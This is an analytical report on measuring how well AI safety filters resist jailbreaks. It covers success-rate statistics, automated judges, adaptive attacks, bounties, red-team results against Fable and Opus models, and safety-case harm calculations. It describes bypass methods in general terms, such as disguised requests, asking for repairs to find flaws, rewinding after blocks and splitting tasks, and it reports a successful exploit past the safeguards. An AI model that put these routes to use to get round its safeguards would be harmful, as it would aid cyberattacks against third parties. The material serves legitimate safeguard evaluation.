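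Real attempts are not independent, so the bound can be far too low. Sending the same blocked request 2,000 times reveals little more than sending it once. If testers try 20 methods 100 times each, and each method either always works or never does, they have only 20 independent results. If all 20 methods fail, the upper bound on the share of methods that work is about 14%. Attackers also learn from each block, so their thousandth try may be much better than their first.

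The chance of success also varies between requests. Two models could each give harmful answers on 20% of single tries. If one always answers the same fifth of the requests and never the rest, its rate is still 20% after 49 tries per request. If the other has a 20% chance on every request, its rate rises to nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a less extreme version of this difference in Llama 2. Changing how randomly the model chose its words left the single-try rate near 20% over most of the range, but greatly changed the rate for the best of 49 tries.

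Even a correctly calculated bound covers only attacks like those in the test, because testers can't take a random sample of the methods that people will think of later. Testers who had seen two thousand disguised requests fail could not have predicted from that result what happened when Amazon's researchers openly asked for repairs.

### Who decides that an attack worked

A simple automated judge searches the answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any answer without one as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that lax judging had inflated success rates. They had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). On average, the phrase search scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did, while the best automated judges were off by about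 0.01.

An earlier team reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from disguising harmful requests in a simple way. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the answers were incoherent or had no useful content. Their automated grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is.

Judges have improved, but they still disagree with human ratings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human ratings on two sets of answers. One set excluded outright refusals and contained 330 answers, 73 of which people had rated as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark matched the human rating 85.5% of the time, but labeling every answer a failure would have matched it 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge labeled 85 answers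 as successes, only 55 of which people had also rated as successes.

The best judge in the comparison, JADES, breaks the forbidden request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. It still counted 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set as successes. Such errors matter most when a model is hard to break, because nearly all the attacks on it fail. The rate that testers should expect to measure is

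measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. With JADES's error rates on this set and a true success rate of 1%, testers would measure about 4.8%, and four in five of their "successes" would be mistakes. The error would usually be smaller in practice, because many failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to judge.

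The same judge can also distort two models' success rates by different amounts. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so testers measure a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

In cybersecurity, testers can often avoid these problems by running the code and checking, for example, whether an exploit reads a secret file. Written advice on planning an attack still needs a judge, as do answers in any subject where trying them out would be dangerous.

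### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses a list of attacks that testers wrote or collected in advance. It is cheap, and a developer can repeat it on every new version to check that old weaknesses have not returned. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, using single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and no other model the partner had tested was more robust.

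The result shows that Fable 5 was well protected against people who copy a method from the internet, at least for single questions. It is much weaker evidence about new methods. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who could develop their own approach, got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours.

An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence for AI agents, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

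Four of the defences were separate filter models, like Fable's classifiers. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. These figures don't predict how well Fable's classifiers would hold up, because the attacker saw the filter's confidence score, whereas a Fable user learns only whether something was blocked. At least three of the four were also small models built mainly to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

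Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacks a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The study's main lesson for Fable is that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

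Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants together broke every case. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successes by hand, because an automated attack scored by an automated judge may produce outputs that the judge wrongly counts as defeating the defence.

### The study of 7,826 harmful requests

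*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the largest automated comparison of Claude models. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, child safety and cybersecurity. An open-weight model without safety training served as the attacker. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

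| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching through many versions of a request | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Revising one request after each refusal | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |

Adaptive attacks again worked far better than fixed ones. Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models, while the adaptive search succeeded on at least one request in 20. The figures in the second row are hard to compare because each model was tested on a different subset of the requests.

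The adaptive attacks usually succeeded early or not at all. More than half of the search's successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps. If every try had the same small chance of success, the successes would have been spread more evenly across the steps, so some requests were probably much easier to unlock than others. The formula for independent tries applies the average success rate to every try, so it would overstate what more attempts of the same kind could achieve.

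Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5. Across the two types of attack Franco ran on all three models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. However, Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 and did not repeat the Fable 5 tests with it. He argues that a better attacker would have raised the rates for all types of attack by similar amounts, whereas the rise was much larger for persuasion. That argument is not fully convincing, because the persuasion attack rewords a request only once, so its success may depend especially on how well the attacker writes. Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

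Five language models from different companies judged the answers that a faster automated scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of the flagged answers and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, 66.5%. Because Franco kept every vote, he could recalculate the success rates for other rules:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
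|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so that result is fairly reliable. Either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the easiest to break, depending on the rule. The choice of rule can change one model's rate more than sevenfold.

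The study's first version, from June 2026, used three judges and a majority vote. One judge confirmed nearly every answer flagged as harmful, so an answer usually needed only one more vote to be counted. That version counted 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, compared with 1,315 and 620 in the revised version. Franco has not had people check a large sample of the answers under either panel. The real number of harmful answers could also be higher, because the panel reviewed only answers that the first scorer had flagged.

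The study mainly tests the models' trained refusals rather than Fable's classifiers. Most of its ten categories, such as hate speech and fraud, lie outside the four subjects the classifiers cover. Franco also says he did not model production safeguards, such as output filters.

The classifiers may still have affected the results, because Franco reached the models through a hosted service. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts in the two shared types of attack, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Some of these empty replies could be classifier blocks. In cybersecurity, attacks succeeded on 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's own tests without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were about equally likely to handle plainly harmful requests safely, so a difference in training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But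 Franco's figures don't distinguish classifier blocks from refusals by the model.

The empty replies also affect the comparison between models. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5's advantage against this attack therefore came almost entirely from replying less often. An empty reply is still a failure for an attacker who wants an answer, so the original rates measure protection better. The adjusted rates are more useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic made the model less cautious.

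### Anthropic's automated attacker

Anthropic tested the cyber filter more directly, with an automated attacker based on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. In each run, the attacker tried to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. The attacker had up to 400 turns, and after a block it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. It could therefore split the task into parts, as a real attacker might.

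With each model's normal safeguards on, the attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic had picked tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so Fable 5's low rate is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. The comparison is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stricter. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

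The 5% may still be too low an estimate for new attacks. Anthropic built the attacker while working to improve the classifiers, which it trained partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. If the attacker in the test used similar methods, many of its attacks would have resembled those in the training data. A stronger attacker model might also find approaches that Opus 4.7 did not.

In another respect, the test was harder for the filters than real use. The attacker could keep going after repeated blocks, which on the real service might lead Anthropic to review or close the account.

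The tasks also can't measure how much harm the filter prevents. Opus 4.8 completed 57% of them with its own safeguards on, so an attacker who failed on Fable 5 could often have succeeded by switching to the older model. The tasks were short and did not include harder work such as the Firefox exploits, where Fable's underlying model had its largest advantage. They can't show whether the filter works better on longer tasks.

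For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised the test and named it rewind-attacker. The attacker could still call the target model up to 400 times and go back after a block. The tasks covered ransomware, data theft, attacks through real software flaws, remote control of infected machines, and programs that copy themselves. An automatic check tested whether the attacker had reached a concrete goal in each task, such as encrypting a victim's files. A separate grader looked for runs that had passed the check by cheating.

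Anthropic also replaced two tasks that no longer worked with seven new ones, isolated the test environment more securely and ran the test eight times per model. These changes make the 5% from June a poor baseline, so Anthropic tested Fable 5 again alongside Fable 5.1. It describes the two models as "comparably robust" in the new test. Franco found that Fable 5.1 was easier to break, but the two results are compatible because Anthropic measured whether an attacker could complete hacking tasks with the deployed filters on, while most of Franco's requests concerned other subjects.

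### Gray Swan's automated attacker

Anthropic's own attacker and tasks could miss the same things its filter misses. Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in breaking AI models, provided a partial check with tasks it created independently. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned from many red-teaming strategies, including real attacks from those competitions.

In one test, Shade tried to get information from Fable 5.1 through conversation, using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the trials are treated as independent, 100 failures in 100 attempts give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate for harmful questions of the same kind. The result is encouraging, but the test was too small to detect a very low success rate, and at such a rate an attacker with thousands of different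 questions could still get some answers.

The other test had 24 scenarios, each with a single file of code containing a known flaw. Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic's policy allows, but never to write a working exploit. With only 24 scenarios, the upper bound on the success rate is about 12%. The security company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. The upper bound would be much lower for those prompts if they were independent, but many were probably variations on the same ideas.

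Gray Swan's scenarios also leave out much of what a real intruder may have to do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a large program and then chaining several steps together.

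## Human red teams: how much effort a bypass takes

Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure or improve it. A skilled human red team with enough time can nearly always get past a language model's safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Testers therefore measure how much time, skill and money a bypass takes, as well as whether it succeeds, because the effort required can still distinguish a strong filter from a weak one.

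Anthropic's goal for Fable 5 was classifiers that would hold up for several days under continuous attack by top experts. It expected them to do so, but did not expect them to be perfect.

### What the hours depend on

Two teams can report very different times for the same filter if they work under different conditions:

| Condition | Why it changes the time |
|---|---|
| Access | Testers who can connect their own software to the model can automate their attempts |
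| Knowledge of the defence | Testers who have attacked an earlier version, or seen the grading rules, start with an advantage |
| Feedback after a block | Testers who can return to an earlier point in the conversation don't have to repeat the steps that worked |
| Tasks | A single answer is easier to get than a long attack with many steps |
| Definition of success | One technique may work on most of the tasks but not all, or get answers with little detail |

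Even under fixed conditions, "time to bypass" can mean the time spent by the tester who succeeded or the time spent by all testers together. In one of Anthropic's tests, the person who found the only serious bypass spent 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The right person can therefore succeed in 30 hours, but the total is a better guide to the cost of hiring testers without knowing which of them will succeed. An average over successful testers alone leaves out everyone who gave up.

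### The first bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic's first large human test of Constitutional Classifiers was a two-month bounty on an early prototype. According to the company's 2025 account for general readers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

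That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that people would be willing to use. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for about a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got it to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

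The two tests took similar numbers of hours but had different results. Anthropic had changed the questions and opened the test to anyone, so the hours alone can't explain the difference.

OpenAI ran a comparable bounty for GPT-5 later that year. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The moderation condition makes the test harder but also more realistic, because an attacker who keeps triggering moderation may lose their account.

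### The 2026 follow-up

Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive classifier designs through bounties, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had API access and tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model wrote without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

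| Design | Queries | High-risk attacks | Of these, worked on all eight questions | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Small model first, larger one on flagged traffic | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
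| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The last design had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks, about 5 per million queries compared with 19 for the first design, but its rate is based on a single attack found in 198,000 queries. If the last design had been as easy to break as the third, participants would have found 1.7 high-risk attacks on average in that many queries, and one or none nearly half the time. At the first design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat discoveries as independent. The evidence that the three newer designs together are better than the first is stronger, because participants found 8 high-risk attacks in about a million queries on the newer designs and 13 in 695,000 on the first.

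The researchers also note that the quickest discovery took longer for the last design than for any other. This is weak evidence too, because the quickest of 13 discoveries is usually faster than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally strong.

Before testing the third design, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and showed participants the old ones with their grading rules. They also paid more for attacks that worked on many questions and less for narrow ones. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Sharing the rules and raising the rewards for broad attacks should have helped the attackers, which makes the later results somewhat more impressive. However, the new questions could have been harder or easier than the old ones.

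Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant found a universal jailbreak for the last design, meaning one that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But elsewhere they define the term as a strategy that consistently works on most of the questions. The one high-risk attack on the last design meets that definition, because it worked on at least six of the eight.

The bounty's participants also missed attacks that others found. Automated search has evaded deployed biology classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third design. The table's zero for that design therefore reflects only the bounty participants' results.

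### How testers attacked Fable 5's cyber filter

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that bounty participants, AISI and several outside companies had tested the cyber filter. Most testers worked on offensive tasks that Anthropic had written for its automated attacker. Some of these tasks took only a few commands, while others took a long series of steps.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Best result |
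|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, about five more on another | A working Firefox exploit |
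| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not reported | No completed task |

Anthropic ran the bounties with Gray Swan. Participants worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where they could write the model's standing instructions and add tools, including access to other companies' models. The tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and participants had to rework their approach for each one.

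AISI's testers had the most success against the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. They combined manual and automated methods, with help from cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not get it to complete long tasks reliably.

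AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks in a short period, so the time they took did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and could not be compared directly with its tests of other models.

Trajectory Labs had the most serious complete success. It got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox despite the Fable safeguards, using one strategy that involved custom software and many attempts. The company had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the filter and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. Starting from nothing would have taken longer. An attacker who keeps working through successive updates has the same advantage, so five days may be a fair estimate of how long an update delays someone who already has a working method.

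Trajectory Labs also broke several simpler tasks, but those methods did not work on other tasks. It then spent roughly five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that had worked well against a biology classifier. The attack got some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but did not produce a universal jailbreak.

10a Labs tried established techniques on one task, creating ransomware. It found that the classifiers reacted to more than risky words and recognised the overall operation once enough of its parts appeared together. ALICE found that the filter blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently, a weakness that affects honest users at least as much as attackers.

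These results roughly fit Anthropic's expectation that the filter would last several days, if it fails only when a red team completes a serious task. If a single useful answer counts as a failure, the filter lasted a few hours. Anthropic intends to block exploit development on the public model, so at least some of the single answers AISI obtained were probably failures under Anthropic's policy.

### Limits on the testers

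Anthropic lists several reasons for caution about the bounties. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Ordinary customers using Fable through the API don't have the first restriction, and can usually avoid the second by resending an earlier version of the conversation.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the filter lets each one through with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. Someone who has to start again after every block completes the task in 2.8% of runs and needs about 115 attempted steps on average. Someone who can repeat just the blocked step needs about 14, so defeating the same filter takes about eight times as much work under the bounty's rules. The difference would be smaller for a filter that responds to the whole operation, as 10a Labs observed,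 because repeating the last step would not remove the evidence already in the conversation.

In the private bounty, identity checks and the short duration also limited the number of attempts. Most of the human effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The public bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5, but the probe had to be trained on Opus 4.8's activations. Since the probe determines which exchanges reach the classifier, a gap in one model's probe might not exist in the other's.

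The substitute also has different abilities and trained refusals. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus models could usually complete, so Opus 4.8's weaker hacking skills probably don't explain most of the failures. But a bypass on Opus 4.8 cannot show how much damage the same bypass would allow on Fable 5, whose underlying model was about ten times as likely to complete a Firefox exploit in Anthropic's capability test.

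According to SC Media, Anthropic called its test tasks "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server. The company added that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks "on our production system". Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit does not contradict that statement, because the testers got it from Opus 4.8. For the same reason, the exploit may fall outside Anthropic's 30 June statement that every reported Fable 5 jailbreak was minor.

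### The later tests of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked Fable 5.1 itself rather than a substitute. Anthropic reports that the two companies used the same tasks as in its earlier system cards. 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts again produced nothing usable as a weapon, and Anthropic quotes the company's finding that refusals were "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks".

In June, Trajectory Labs got a Firefox exploit past the Fable safeguards, but it later could not get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 without help from a second model. This suggests that the filter had improved, but the two tests may have differed in length and staffing. Anthropic reports 74 hours for the later test, but for the earlier one it gives only the number of days that some parts took. It does not give the number of testers for either.

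Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This does not rule out bypasses at the lower levels of its severity scale.

### What AISI's trend shows

AISI's trend report gives some idea of how much developers can improve a filter. It compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, both tested with forbidden requests about biology. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak to the first system. For the second, AISI had to develop a new one, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

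The report credits additional layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety rules before answering. It counts an attack as successful if the model complies with a high proportion of requests, without checking whether a novice could understand and use the answers. So the 7 hours can't be compared directly with the 27 to 100 hours in Anthropic's bounties, where answers had to contain a certain amount of detail.

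The figures also apply only to biology, which is one of the best defended subjects. AISI found that the same model often took much less effort to jailbreak on other subjects, and suggests that developers can more easily block subjects with few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so the fact that a biology filter takes a long time to bypass is poor evidence that a cyber filter would too, even one built by the same method.

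A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak either. Using data from a public competition, AISI compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Robustness seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into the safeguards.

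### Does surviving a test make a filter robust?

When skilled testers fail to break a filter, its developer can conclude that it is robust only if the testers were at least as able and motivated as real attackers and had as much time. They must also have attacked the system that the public uses and looked for the results that attackers want.

#### Skill and motivation

The private bounty's result alone would have made Fable 5's safeguards look stronger than they were. All 2,000 bounty submissions failed, while AISI got forbidden answers within a few hours. Part of the difference is that bounty participants had to complete a task to succeed, whereas AISI also reported single answers. AISI could also use automated methods and consult cybersecurity experts.

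Paying only for success may discourage the long, uncertain work that a strong filter requires. If the person who found the one high-risk attack on the last design of 2026 had received the maximum prize of $35,000, the payment would have averaged about $20 an hour over all 1,736 hours of work. A skilled tester could earn more elsewhere, and someone with a valuable method might prefer to keep or sell it. A criminal group or a government may spend much more than the prize.

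Anthropic continued the private bounty as hourly paid work because the challenge was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants engaged. That difficulty is some evidence that the filter is strong. But if participants were losing interest, the lack of successes also partly reflects how soon they stopped.

#### Time

About 1,000 hours of work without a universal jailbreak still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how quickly one could be found. If every hour has the same small chance of producing one, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in less than a week. The public bounty's result is therefore compatible with a filter that a small professional team could break within days.

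How the hours were divided among participants also matters, but Anthropic did not report how many people took part in the public bounty. A thousand hours could mean 500 people working two hours each or 10 people working 100 hours each. In the 2026 bounties, the people who found serious attacks typically needed about 30 hours. If most participants in the Fable bounty stopped after an afternoon, few worked long enough to find an attack of that kind. The average of 100 attempts an hour also suggests that many attempts were quick variations.

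Time also limits expert tests. AISI was still improving its attack at launch, and 10a Labs' 20 hours equal half a working week for one person.

#### The tested system and the deployed one

Developers keep changing their filters, so a result can soon be out of date. For example, the tests in the June system card all predate the classifier Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned in July. A filter that blocks more requests should usually be harder to get past, but a change can also introduce faults. Cunningham and colleagues found during their tests that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, even if the classifier worked perfectly.

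Each new model also needs new tests. Fable 5.2 needs its own probe, so the results for Fable 5.1 do not automatically apply to it. Testers could start by repeating the earlier attacks on it, which is much quicker than looking for new ones. If any still worked, an old weakness would remain, but if they all failed, testers would still not know how long a new attack would take.

#### Tasks and success

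Testers mainly find what they are told to look for. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws by asking for repairs. That bypass would not have earned a prize offered for creating ransomware or taking over a system. In September, Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, so some of the same behaviour no longer counted as a bypass. A developer that permits more can therefore count fewer bypasses even if its model behaves as before.

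The bounty's rule that the tested model must do all the key intellectual work had a similar effect. It kept participants from claiming a prize for another model's work. But a real attacker cares only about the finished attack, and the split tasks on Fable 5.1 showed that a guarded model can contribute useful parts of one.

A more informative test would pay skilled people by the hour to attack the deployed system with a paying customer's access. Some should already know an earlier version of the filter, as Trajectory Labs did. The developer would publish how long each person worked, including those who failed. It would also record separately how long each person took to get a first useful answer, complete a first task and find a method that worked on most tasks. For Fable 5, those three times could range from a few hours to longer than anyone has yet tested.

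## From test results to a claim that the safeguards are adequate

A filter that takes a skilled team five days to bypass may be adequate against some attackers and harms but not others. Five days of expert work would put off most amateurs but barely delay a foreign intelligence service. The delay may be long enough if the bypass yields one minor exploit, and far too short if it provides help with a biological weapon. A developer that claims a filter is robust therefore has to name the attackers, the harms, the period covered and the amount of risk it considers tolerable.

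A safety case puts such a claim in writing, with the evidence for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one kind, the inability case, in which the developer argues that the model cannot do the dangerous work at all. Anthropic can't argue this for Fable 5, whose underlying model builds working exploits, so any safety case for Fable has to rest on the safeguards.

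Anthropic's public claims are only partly specific. It aims for Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, but does not say how much harm would be tolerable. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as rigorous as they are now, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In a redacted May 2025 report on those protections, Anthropic also said that its own standard did not require strong assurance against threats it judged less likely. Anthropic is open about these limits, but an outsider cannot tell from them how much risk it accepts.

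### Five steps from the UK institute

AISI proposed a procedure for making such claims in February 2025. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
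3. Collect evidence, such as red-team results and automated attacks, and have outsiders either gather it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

The first step makes the developer responsible for preventing users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, whereas a usage policy only tells users not to. But the five steps include no minimum standard, so a developer could follow them all and still set itself an easy requirement. Publishing the justification would at least let outsiders object.

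### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use red-team results to decide whether to release a model. In its hypothetical example, the model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

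Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers past the safeguards, in any order and by any method, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

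Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. A tester who would have lost an account keeps working, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to open a new one. A separate team estimates that time by trying to bypass the identity checks.

The developer then calculates

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × *s*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. That share depends on how long attackers keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time:

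*s* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time attackers invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who invests time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all attackers.

Safeguards reduce *s* by making the same progress take longer. Suppose someone with the unguarded model would reach a given chance of success after *w* weeks, and getting the necessary answers past the safeguards takes *E* weeks. With the guarded model, that person would reach the same chance after *w* + *E* weeks. The developer repeats the calculation for a world without the model. The difference between the two results is the harm the release adds, which the developer compares with a threshold set in advance.

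### An invented example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half of those still trying give up every four weeks, and everyone who keeps going long enough succeeds. The attack takes 40 weeks of work without an AI model and eight weeks with an unguarded one. It requires 40 answers that the filter should block, and the red team needed two working days to get each one. The filter therefore adds 80 working days, or 16 weeks, so the attack takes 24 weeks with the filtered model.

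One attacker in 64 lasts that long, so about 1.6 attacks succeed each year and cause $15.6 million of damage. Without the model, the damage would be about $1 million. The release adds roughly $15 million a year, which is acceptable if the developer has set its threshold at $20 million. The result changes a great deal with the time a bypass takes:

| Bypass | Total weeks needed | Successes per year | Harm added per year |
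|---|---|---|---|
| Two days for each answer | 24 | 1.6 | $15 million |
| One day for each answer | 16 | 6.3 | $62 million |
| Five days to find one technique that unlocks all 40 answers | 9 | 21 | $209 million |
| The same technique, after someone publishes it | 8 | 25 | $249 million |

Halving the time to bypass quadruples the damage here, because fewer people give up before they succeed. The third row matters more for Fable. Five days of work on a universal jailbreak would delay an attacker by only one week, so the filter would prevent little of the harm that the unguarded model could do. A filter that takes several days to bypass is a strong result only if attackers have to repeat that work for every task.

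Publication removes the remaining delay and could also attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled as well, the added harm would be about $500 million.

### Keeping the estimate current

Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing for as long as the model is in use. Red-teamers would have months to look for weaknesses, and could search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimate was on course to exceed the threshold, the developer would have one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

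To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still had weeks of other work. In the invented example, someone who started on the day the jailbreak was published would need eight weeks to finish. Someone already halfway through the 24 weeks would need only four more, so a repair after a month would stop newcomers but come too late for people further along.

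This reasoning works much less well for hacking. The researchers assume that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and they leave faster threats as an open problem. They also say that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious damage. A model that can turn a known flaw into an exploit in one long session might finish its part of an attack in an afternoon. To stop such an attack, a developer needs automatic detection and a way to cut off access within hours.

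### How reliable the estimate is

The test requests have to represent what attackers would ask for. That is easier for a weapon that can be made in only a few known ways than for hacking, where there are many ways into a network. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get those past the filter, they probably can't get more obviously harmful ones past it either. Anthropic's simple test tasks partly serve this purpose.

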